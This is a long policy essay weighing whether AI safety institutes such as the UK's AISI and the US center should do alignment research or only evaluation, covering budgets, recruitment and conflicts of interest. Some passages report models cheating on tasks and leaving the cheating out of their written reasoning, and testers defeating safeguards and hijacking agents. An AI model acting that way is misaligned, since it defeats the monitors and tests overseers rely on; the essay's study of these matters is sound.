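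The best reply, from the same paper, is that companies also build absorptive capacity through manufacturing and by sending staff for advanced training. An institute's equivalent of manufacturing is testing. People who build simulated networks and read transcripts probably learn enough to follow new work on evaluation and much of the work on safeguards, but they would be less able to judge a proof about debate. Absorptive capacity is therefore a good reason to employ scientists who work directly with models, but a weaker reason to have them invent alignment methods.

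### Would good researchers join just to run tests?

A more practical argument is that talented people won't take a job that consists of routine testing, or won't stay in it. Irving's recruitment is the best-documented case. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving recalled asking what he would do there if other people already had evaluations covered. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. An institute that only ran tests couldn't have offered him that freedom. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has attracted other strong candidates despite paying less than the private sector.

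But research freedom wasn't Irving's main reason for joining. He wanted to inform governments and help society coordinate, and he thought the shortage of people was even worse in technical work close to policy than in safety research in general. He later wrote that he had seen the move as setting technical safety research aside. Research freedom also didn't keep him at AISI. He left in 2026 to return to California for family reasons, and according to 80,000 Hours he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. This is only one case, and accounts of why people joined come only from those who accepted. Accounts from people who turned AISI down would be more useful.

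Higher pay might solve part of the recruitment problem. IFP thinks the US center would have to pay its senior researchers more than the top of the normal federal scale to compete with industry. Interesting work might solve more of it, but that work needn't be mitigation research. Someone who enjoys designing experiments could have a good career studying how models cheat. The recruitment argument is strongest against institutes that would only run other people's tests.

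### Work that companies and universities leave undone

In the standard economic view, companies do too little research when competitors can exploit the results. Safety research looks like a clear case, because a company that develops and publishes a better safeguard pays the whole cost while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Companies are also racing one another. Irving told TIME in 2024 that even labs that want to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

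Cohen and Levinthal argue that leaks can also encourage research. When outside knowledge is hard to absorb, a company has to do its own research before it can use what leaks from its competitors. They found signs of this in the chemical and electrical equipment industries. The effect should be weaker when one company's progress cuts deeply into another's profits, as it presumably does among AI developers. AI safety research is therefore still likely to be undersupplied, but direct evidence would be useful.

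Applications to the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for alignment research, suggest that many capable people wanted to do this research but lacked the money. Irving reported in a social media post that he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries. They thought about 100 were very promising, but needed another £13–17 million to fund them. By February 2026, total funding had reached £27 million and AISI had announced a first group of 60 projects.

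That is also the main weakness of the argument. If the problem is a lack of money, a government can provide it without employing alignment researchers, apart from the few it needs to choose among applications. IFP's paper, for example, calls for the US center to produce "answers the market won't", but mostly through evaluation. Even for tests of hidden backdoors, which it considers an open research problem, the paper keeps its staffing estimate down because people outside government can do much of the work. Undersupply justifies public spending, but it justifies government laboratories mainly where the research depends on information kept secret from outsiders.

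### What remains when access is lost

In September 2026 AISI temporarily lost some of its pre-deployment access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded that any UK strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious" (quoted in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew nearly the opposite lesson, that AISI has plenty to offer besides testing unreleased models. They suggest research on neglected topics such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

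Some of AISI's research could certainly continue without developers' cooperation. In October 2026 it published a study testing whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard. The filtering was effective, but its effect might not last if somebody trained the model further. AISI needed no developer's permission to study these models, and mathematical work on debate needs even less from developers.

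Other safety research depends on AI companies almost as much as testing does. Irving accepts that some of it is easiest to do inside a company, including anything that needs very large training runs or full access to the internals of the best models. When AISI tested safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, it relied on tools and details that the companies hadn't made public. Its control researchers try to imitate the systems that companies use internally, and these imitations would go out of date if the companies stopped talking to them.

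An institute that only evaluates would also still have work, because it could test open-weight models, and closed ones after their release. But even released models can be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off because it couldn't separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. The University of Surrey responded with advice that governments should negotiate guarantees of access with one another and invest in the talent they can afford. Talent helps in such a crisis, but it can't replace access, because a team that has spent a year on alignment theory still can't tell a minister what next month's model will be able to do.

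### Employing researchers, directing research and doing it

Supporters of in-house research sometimes fail to distinguish between three arrangements. A public body can employ researchers to advise officials and judge other people's work, set research questions and pay others to answer them, or run experiments and prove theorems itself.

Setting an agenda clearly requires people with research expertise, and if Cohen and Levinthal are right, more than one or two of them. It doesn't require an institute to do most of the research. For the Alignment Project, AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for separate disciplines, so that specialists can go straight to the ones in their field. One body can also set the questions while another funds the research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have AISI develop research plans with ARIA, the British government's agency for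 high-risk research, and lend ARIA its technical teams. They don't want AISI to become a research funder itself, because they fear that this would overstretch its technical staff.

Directing research well does seem to require doing some of it. AISI described some of its priority areas in much more detail than others, which it said was largely because it or its collaborators had already worked on them. For further ideas, it referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research group Redwood. In fields where AISI had less experience, developers' priorities could therefore shape the agenda again. This is probably the best evidence that an institute needs its own research to set its agenda, and it supports a fairly modest amount of in-house work, enough to know where the hard problems are in each field the institute wants to direct.

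An AI safety institute's influence can reach a head of government. At the end of November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter in Parliament and promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain chairs the group in 2027.

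The directors could have learned from capability tests how fast models were improving. To judge the safety techniques, they needed staff who knew mitigation research well, though a team of well-read evaluators might have reached the same view. AISI will need more of that knowledge for its next task. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and to do so it will have to work out what developers should do as well as what their models can do.

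## Why might evaluation and coordination be the proper role?

Almost nobody argues that an AI safety institute should do no research. People who favour a narrower institute usually defend one part of the case for limiting it to evaluation and coordination, and several of them want it to do more than test models.

Early in 2025 the new Trump administration suggested that federal agencies consider firing recently hired staff, which at the US institute meant nearly everyone. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, responded in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government should be able to assess whether frontier models could cause catastrophes "in the hands of determined malicious actors". The institute already did this, so he wanted the administration to keep it and give it more money.

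Ball had a larger role in mind for later. He imagined a hospital executive who wants an AI system to update health records but can't tell whether it is reliable enough, and whose state regulator doesn't know either. The institute could help by building and giving away tools for making realistic tests, publishing guidelines for test makers, and perhaps paying for new tests in particular industries. That covers most kinds of evaluation work, including some research. Ball neither proposed nor opposed having the institute work on safeguards or alignment. One reader who replied to him wanted a narrower role, arguing that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and would have left most industries' tests to their existing regulators.

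Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* also called for an agency dedicated to evaluation and for Congress to help continue the institute's "scientific and technical work". The dispute is therefore mostly about mitigation research and how much evaluation science an institute should do itself.

### How much does evaluating cost?

Institutes don't have enough people or money to do everything. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a House committee that experts who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If an institute assigns one of them to alignment research, it has one fewer person to test new models. At the end of September 2026, none of the US center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

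IFP drew up two budgets for the US center. For $26 million a year, a "limited" center could run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. For $84 million, an "equipped" center could carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The larger budget breaks down as follows:

| Purpose | Cost per year | Staff |
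|---|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts, grants and computing power | about $32 million | |
| Total | up to $84 million | |

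The staff numbers are each cost divided by about $350,000, IFP's figure for the full yearly cost of one technical employee. By IFP's percentages, the $32 million includes roughly $7 million for contracts and grants and $6 million for computing power.

IFP would spend 1.8 times as much on developing tests and standards as on monitoring the field and running tests. The ratio is a rough guide to the relative cost of developing and running tests, because the first amount also pays for standards on matters such as securing government data centres, and the second for studying how other countries use AI. Running tests is still clearly cheaper than developing them. But an institute that did only the monitoring and testing, which IFP budgets at $13.7 million, would need about $22 million a year in total, assuming it spent the same share on support, contracts and computing as IFP's equipped center.

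The US center had about $15 million in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Even with $26 million, IFP's limited center couldn't work with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), add AI incidents to industry standards, or actively protect companies' AI secrets from theft, and it would have little say in what the intelligence agencies collect about foreign AI projects. It would keep its core tests of new American and foreign models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and a small team to represent the US in standards bodies.

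A $15 million center would have to drop all of that and cut about 20 more posts. On the same proportions as before, $26 million pays for about 46 people and $15 million for about 26. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, assumed that a thorough examination of a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, 26 people could cover two threats, perhaps hacking and biological weapons, with two people left to build new tests, follow Chinese models, help write standards and talk to the industry.

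IFP expects development costs to fall because finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". AISI's hacking ranges suggest this is too hopeful, since the best model has already solved them. If an institute has to keep replacing its tests, most of the $24.6 million becomes a permanent expense.

Leaving out mitigation research also doesn't make an institute cheap. IFP's budgets include very little of it beyond some collaboration with outside researchers, yet the $84 million budget is about what Britain spends on AISI, which also studies alignment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives AISI's annual funding as £66 million and counts more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this funding at almost six times the US center's, while the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at eight times. The two figures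 probably differ because the Associated Press doesn't count the loan.

Judging by IFP's figures, scarce resources are a good reason for a small institute to stick to evaluation and coordination, but a much weaker reason for a large one. At an institute with $15 million, a single alignment team could use up the money for testing an entire category of threat, while an institute with £66 million can afford to choose what it works on. Closing AISI's alignment team could also free money without freeing many testers, because a mathematician who joined to work on debate might not agree to search transcripts for cheating.

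The shortage of money is also partly a political choice. IFP points out that its larger budget is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would write the center into law and provide $20 million, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

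Comparing these budgets with more ambitious ones does not show how much research costs. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for an enlarged US center that would also do research on making AI reliable and secure. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. IFP's $84 million falls within that yearly range, and much of the difference in cost may come from the secure computing facilities in the larger plan.

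### Leaving research to people who already do it

Universities, charities and AI companies all do safety research, and governments already have agencies that fund science. ARIA is one such agency in Britain, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't want AISI to become a research funder as well. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes a more general worry that institutes may duplicate the work of bodies that already have the staff and money for it.

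*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives some reasons for using outsiders even to build tests. In-house development is expensive and doesn't help an independent testing industry grow. Public agencies also tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, while a start-up can risk money on an unusual new method. And if one institute builds all the tests, a budget cut could leave a country with none.

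They argue that an institute should build its own test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information and deep access to the model. They say it should pay several outside groups to test whether a model helps people use information that is already public, and perhaps make the AI companies develop some of these tests too. It should also pay outsiders for hacking tests that need no access to a model's internals. AISI has gone further by building its own hacking ranges.

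The same reasoning probably applies even more strongly to alignment theory, since universities can do much of it as well as a ministry can. IFP similarly assigns few staff to tests of general ability because companies already do these well.

But IFP still wants the US center to run and check some of those tests as an independent evaluator. Two teams that study the same question can catch each other's mistakes, and a company may not publish what it finds. Stein and colleagues mention oil companies, which learned about climate change from their own research but had little incentive to share it. AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack were useful because they partly duplicated Anthropic's.

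The British ministry's founding paper for AISI argued that in a field this new and fast-moving, governments must develop "their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). This is a good reason to employ experts, but it doesn't settle what they should work on. An institute could ask of each project whether anybody else would do it, and whether a second, independent answer would be worth paying for. Somebody else would usually build a new benchmark for general mathematics, and a second one wouldn't usually be worth paying for. An independent check on a company's claim that its latest model is safer would be worth paying for even if the company had done its own work carefully.

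### What can only a government do?

Economists would tell an institute to pursue its comparative advantage, the work that requires it to give up the least other work. Unlike a university, a government holds classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, can bring rival companies and foreign officials together, and can claim to test products on the public's behalf.

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mainly American, and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves when the information was sensitive, the companies' claims were expensive to check, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. Advanced AI looks more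 like aviation on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take on safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave routine ones to private firms under public oversight. Their study describes who does what in each industry but didn't measure which arrangement works best.

Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, even for evaluations of biological risks. Evaluators can learn a lot by asking a model to troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory method, which involves no secrets.

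Institutes' ability to bring people together may be a more lasting advantage. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that institutes are well placed to help write standards. The main international bodies, ISO and IEC, wait for their members to propose topics and typically revise a standard every five years, which is very slow for AI. They also charge for most of their standards.

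Fort suggests that institutes work in several groups at once. A group of like-minded countries could agree relatively quickly on how much risk makes a model unacceptable, but other countries might not see the result as legitimate. The United States and China could focus on something both need, such as incident response plans. A worldwide group would have the most legitimacy but move the slowest.

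An institute can also coordinate evaluation within its own government. In March 2026 the US center agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, assess AI tools. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that the center will supply methods for checking how secure and reliable AI systems are when agencies use them for their own work. A university could design such methods, but it would struggle to get agencies across the government to adopt them.

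But all of these roles depend on expertise. Fort puts technical staff first among the institutes' strengths and expects them to do "foundational scientific research" in support of standards. Stein and colleagues tell institutes to develop a science of evaluations by doing audits themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues add that evaluators may need to know a lot about how a test was built before they can interpret its results. An institute that stopped doing evaluation science to concentrate on its natural advantages would gradually lose some of them.

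Comparative advantage is a better guide to choosing research topics than to deciding whether to do research. Some mitigation work needs knowledge that governments hold. For example, researchers training a filter to block help with chemical weapons must know which details would be most useful to an attacker, and officials may be the only people who can tell them. Proving theorems about debate as an AI safety method doesn't require that kind of knowledge. An institute that followed this reasoning strictly would work on the filter itself and pay a university to work on the theorems.

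### Is testing models enough?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has criticised AISI's reliance on testing, and it doesn't want an institute that only evaluates. Its *Safety first?* (2024) argues that model tests alone cannot show that AI is safe, drawing on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluation and regulation.

Developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use. They also keep changing their models. A small adjustment after the test can override a safety feature, and the released version may differ from the one an institute examined.

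The Ada Lovelace Institute's most basic objection is that safety depends on how people use a system. Regulators can judge a cancer drug because they know roughly who will take it and why, and can weigh the benefits against the harms. A general-purpose model might end up in a homework app or a hospital, and a laboratory test of the model reveals very little about its safety in either setting.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries and test AI products where people use them. It also wanted Parliament to give AISI and the regulators power to demand access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. Safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, so companies might have to pay a levy. The institute also called for "independent public interest research into AI safety" as a counterweight to research by and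 for the industry. According to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, its fuller report, from July 2024, recommended investing in more robust evaluations, including work to understand how models operate.

Some of this criticism is out of date. In May 2024, three of the four leading developers had not given AISI the early access it had asked for, but AISI has since tested many models before release. It also tests models in simulated company networks, which are more realistic than a list of questions. But the objection about context still holds, and it counts against a purely evaluative institute at least as much as against one that does research. Araujo and colleagues thought evaluations were especially promising because a pass or a fail could trigger an action that everyone had agreed on in advance. Without such an agreement, or a regulator to enforce it,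 a company can release a model despite a worrying result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique therefore supports coordination, particularly with regulators, but gives little reason to give up research.

### Would a narrow remit protect an institute from politics?

Ball thought defining "AI safety" broadly had been a political mistake. Under President Biden the term covered everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction, which made it polarising. Many people in Washington came to believe that the US institute was trying to make AI "woke", although Ball knew of nothing it had published that fitted that description. If the institute kept to hacking, weapons and other threats to physical safety, both parties could support it.

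There is some evidence that he was right. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill. He had offered and then withdrawn an amendment to give the center $100 million a year, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. The center also has conservative support outside Congress. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine *City Journal*, says that the center "has the right focus but needs more capacity".

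But a narrow remit did not keep the center out of trouble, and its troubles in 2026 did not come from straying into alignment theory or algorithmic bias. In April the White House removed the center's new director after four days, partly because of the administration's antipathy to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. According to Transformer, the center also played only a small part that month in the decision to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

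Testing may be the most politically exposed work an institute does. An evaluation can embarrass a named company just before a product launch, or show a president that an American model is dangerous or a Chinese one is catching up. A paper on the mathematics of debate will rarely annoy anyone powerful. Narrowing the remit probably helped the center survive a change of government, but didn't give it influence or freedom to publish. Congress could do more to protect the center by writing its duties into law, as Obernolte's bill would.

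Narrowing an institute's remit also has drawbacks. Iyer reports concerns that a focus on safety sidelines other harms from AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that existing tests were especially bad at measuring effects on minority groups. An institute that drops such subjects to please one government may struggle to resume work on them under the next. A separate reason for a narrow remit is that helping developers with safeguards could compromise an institute's judgement of them.

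### Can safety research speed up AI?

Some research on making models safer also makes them more useful, and selling more useful models gives companies more money to build the next ones. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. A public institute that published something similar might shorten the time governments have to prepare for more capable models.

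It is reasonable to worry that some mitigation research by institutes would speed up AI development and deployment. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably are valuable to the companies selling it, and monitors that catch a misbehaving agent could lead companies to give their agents more freedom. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers have far more researchers and computing power than any institute and might have found the same methods within months.

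An institute that only evaluated models could still help speed up AI. A realistic hacking range is useful for both measuring and training a model's skill. Research on elicitation, such as AISI's study of token budgets, shows people how to get better performance from an existing model. Stein and colleagues warn that audits of highly capable models may reveal ways to misuse them, and that test questions can leak into developers' training data. A proof about the limits of debate would probably do less to speed up AI than a public cyber range or a guide to elicitation.

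An institute worried about speeding up AI would do better to review each paper and test before release than to close its alignment team and keep publishing its hacking tests. AISI keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. *Frontier AI Auditing* agrees that evaluators shouldn't publish everything, at least not immediately. But it finds that governments generally publish little about their assessments, and that AISI is unusually open. Too much secrecy would hurt the smaller institutes, which rely on borrowed tests, and would prevent outside scientists from checking the results.

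## Does research with developers weaken an institute's judgement of them?

Suppose an institute spends three months attacking a filter that a developer built to stop its model from helping with biological weapons. The staff find 12 ways around the filter and suggest how to rebuild it. The developer takes the advice, and all 12 attacks now fail. A minister then asks the institute whether the filter works.

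Auditors call this problem self-review, which means judging work one helped to produce. Staff who report that the filter is still weak would be criticising their own advice, so they have a motive to go easy on it. Even honest staff would find the filter hard to judge, because they have already recommended changes that would stop every attack they could think of. If they can't find a new attack, the filter may be strong, or they may only have run out of ideas.

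A milder version of this happened between May and August 2025, when AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI then announced AISI's view that the collaboration had left the safeguards "substantially strengthened". AISI was judging changes it had prompted, though its staff hadn't designed the safeguards. OpenAI had also measured its monitoring system against attacks AISI had found, and a good score on those mainly shows that the known weaknesses have been fixed.

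AISI found that the system had improved but did not certify it as safe. By the end, its staff could still defeat the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

Anthropic went further and developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The classifier sorts dangerous conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reported that the company was already using it and that early data suggested it worked well. If the government wants a second opinion on the classifier, many of the officials best qualified to give one will work for the agency that helped build it.

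### The rule for financial auditors

Accountants have argued for decades about auditors reviewing their own work. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from other work for Enron as from the audit. The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which bars auditors from selling nine broad types of other service to the public companies they audit. These include bookkeeping and designing financial information systems, so an auditor can't check accounts that it kept itself.

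Economists disagree about whether such a ban should help. An audit firm that expects years of profitable work from a client has a reason not to upset it. But a firm that also advises the client learns more about the business and may audit it better. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* pooled earlier studies and found that higher fees to auditors for other services were associated with worse financial reporting. Companies that paid higher fees manipulated their earnings more, and their auditors were less likely to warn that they might fail. However, the overall correlation was only 0.02, which would explain about 0.04% of the variation in quality. Researchers had also measured quality in such different ways that the average is hard to interpret.

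According to the meta-analysis, the drafters of the law relied on a study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, who found that companies paying more for other services made more unusual accounting adjustments that raised their profits. At least three later papers challenged the finding. The accounting scholar Jere Francis suspected that politics played a part in their publication, because leading journals rarely publish replications and the original result had upset the accounting establishment.

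The effects of a narrower rule were easier to isolate. In 2006 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the 2002 law, restricted the tax services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Lennox, in *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?*, compared companies that sharply cut their purchases of these services with companies that the rule hardly affected. He found no detectable effect on audit quality, and neither did another study. Notbohm and Valencia (2021), in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions*, looked again at the audits most affected. An early version, *Audit Quality Effects of PCAOB’s 2006 Tax Service Restrictions*, reported some evidence that the restrictions had worked.

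The evidence for separating auditing from other services is therefore weak, but the 2002 ban may still have helped. The same law also required inspections of audit firms and rotation of the partners in charge, so the ban's own effect is hard to isolate.

AI safety institutes also differ from auditors in the pressure they face. Companies pay their auditors, whereas an institute is funded mostly by public money (though AI companies have contributed to AISI's Alignment Project) and loses no fees when it criticises a developer. This largely protects it from the pressure that worried Congress. But an institute can lose access, a risk auditors hardly face. A public company must have an audit and can only choose who does it, while a developer can usually turn an institute away altogether.

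Auditors also check accounts against detailed published standards, so a second firm can tell whether the first did its job. Nobody has agreed on comparable standards for a safe AI model, so a tester's sympathies can influence the result more. The accounting studies also measure average effects across many companies, so a correlation of 0.02 offers little reassurance to a minister, who has more reason to fear one mistaken judgement about a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

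### What the agreements contain

The American institute has combined testing with research since its first agreements with developers, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024). It added three more companies in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The main British text is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by DSIT, the former technology ministry. The table compares what the parties disclosed, including in their statements about the British deal.

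| | US, August 2024 | US, May 2026 | UK, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Google DeepMind |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Research | How to evaluate risks and how to reduce them | "Targeted research" on capabilities and AI security | Safety, security and the resilience of society |
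| Feedback | Possible safety improvements | Information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" | Exchange of technical information |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Joint reports and papers |

Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding. The British one is not binding either. The US center has since renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson described the agreements as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

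NIST said very little about how it handles conflicts between research and testing. In its two announcements, it didn't say whether a developer may read or delay a report before publication, or whether staff who advise a company also test its models. Within a week of the brief May 2026 account, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed it. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

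The British government published its full memorandum with Google DeepMind, which runs for three years and involves no money. Its sentence on conflicts of interest covers only future government purchases. That concern is reasonable, since the memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Google's Gemini model for English schools. But the government also tests Gemini, and the memorandum does not address whether AISI can judge a research partner's models fairly.

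Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, reports that when a journalist asked Google DeepMind that question, William Isaac, a principal scientist there, didn't answer it directly. Isaac called the research agreement "a separate kind of relationship", focused more on future questions than on current models, and promised that the researchers would publish their results. He didn't explain how the two sides would keep it separate.

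The research topics offer some reassurance. *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the effects of AI on the economy and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) adds the social and emotional effects of AI. Most of this research has no direct bearing on whether AISI should call the next Gemini model dangerous. Monitoring is the exception, because Google could use the joint work to build a safeguard that AISI would then have to test.

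### Which conflicts does research cause?

Self-review comes from helping a particular developer with a particular safeguard. AISI researchers who prove theorems about debate or study why models cheat aren't reviewing anybody's product. Even an institute that does no research creates a little self-review whenever it tells a developer what is wrong and then tests the repaired version. It could avoid this completely only by withholding its findings from the people who could act on them.

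The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's work on safeguards, informing governments and helping developers make their systems more secure. In the US, NIST has credited its center's "research and evaluations" with improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Taking credit for such improvements gives an institute a small stake in believing that they worked.

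Institutes depend on developers for access because testing is voluntary, which has little to do with research. This dependence most affects an institute that only tests unreleased models. Developers can withhold a model, as Anthropic did from AISI in September 2026, and an institute's director may consider this when deciding how blunt to make a report. Private testers have the same problem because AI companies can limit their access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press.

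Research can increase or reduce an institute's dependence on developers. Joint projects and priority access give the institute more to lose from a quarrel with a developer. But if its staff can also study open-weight models or alignment theory, they will still have useful work after a quarrel.

Developers can also help an institute politically, which creates another kind of obligation. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI urged the federal government to strengthen the US center, and its representatives talked to officials about preserving the center's power, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI may simply think the center does good work, but it is still awkward for a small agency to owe some of its political support to a company whose models it tests.

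A shared outlook is harder to detect, because people who have it don't feel pressured. Institutes recruit from the few companies whose models they test. AISI's alignment team, for example, built its first plan around debate, which Irving had brought with him from industry. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares to lead the US center in April 2026. Giving up shares removes a financial interest in a former employer, but it doesn't remove friendships or habits of thought.

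These careers don't show how often people move between institutes and developers, or whether moving changes their findings. Former employees can also be tougher critics. Irving later complained of groupthink in the companies' safety teams, which somebody who had never worked in one might not have noticed. An institute that only evaluated models would need many of the same people, since few others know how developers build frontier models. Joint research doesn't create a shared outlook, but the shared projects and papers probably strengthen it.

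AISI's published record suggests that it is willing to criticise its partners' models. In July and August 2026, less than a year after OpenAI and Anthropic had praised its help with their safeguards, AISI published reports on cheating and on the July accident that reflected badly on both companies' models. The cheating study also found that models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, which is a problem for the monitoring methods that AISI studies with Google DeepMind. This is decent evidence of independence, but it comes only from findings AISI chose to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone softened or shelved a report.

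### What joint work buys

Developers and institutes reply that keeping a distance would make the tests worse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies on biological misuse, and versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as monitors, and OpenAI switched off the system that would normally ban the testers. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so the testers could find faults that attackers might need much longer to discover.

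Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes a similar case. Both institutes tested several early versions of the company's classifiers and could see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell when they were getting closer to a successful attack. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure the whole safeguard instead of fixing a single flaw. Anthropic thinks one-off evaluations are useful, but that outside teams find more complicated faults once they have had time to learn a system.

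In the US center's work on ChatGPT Agent, for example, staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They kept working and eventually combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, one that hijacks an AI agent. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team with only a week and no further contact with the company might well have recorded both flaws as harmless.

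The eWeek article *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still uncover problems, but that an institute shut out before release misses the period when the developer can still change its safeguards.

Most of these accounts come from the companies, with the institutes' approval, and none of the parties had much reason to mention a collaboration that achieved little. The accounts are still specific enough to show convincingly that repeated testing is valuable. They give less support to joint research, because attacking a safeguard and reporting its weaknesses is evaluation under almost any definition. An institute could do all of this without writing a paper with a developer or designing a filter for one.

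### Reducing the conflicts

An institute can deal with self-review most directly by using separate teams. The people who helped with a safeguard write down everything they know about it, and colleagues who had no part in it run the final tests and draw the conclusions. Some knowledge will be lost in the handover. An institute could also rotate its testers among companies, much as the 2002 law rotates audit partners. Both measures need staff, and the US center, which is allocated $10 million a year, could hardly afford two teams of experts on biological weapons. Separate teams also don't protect the institute's access, because both teams would lose it if the developer took offence.

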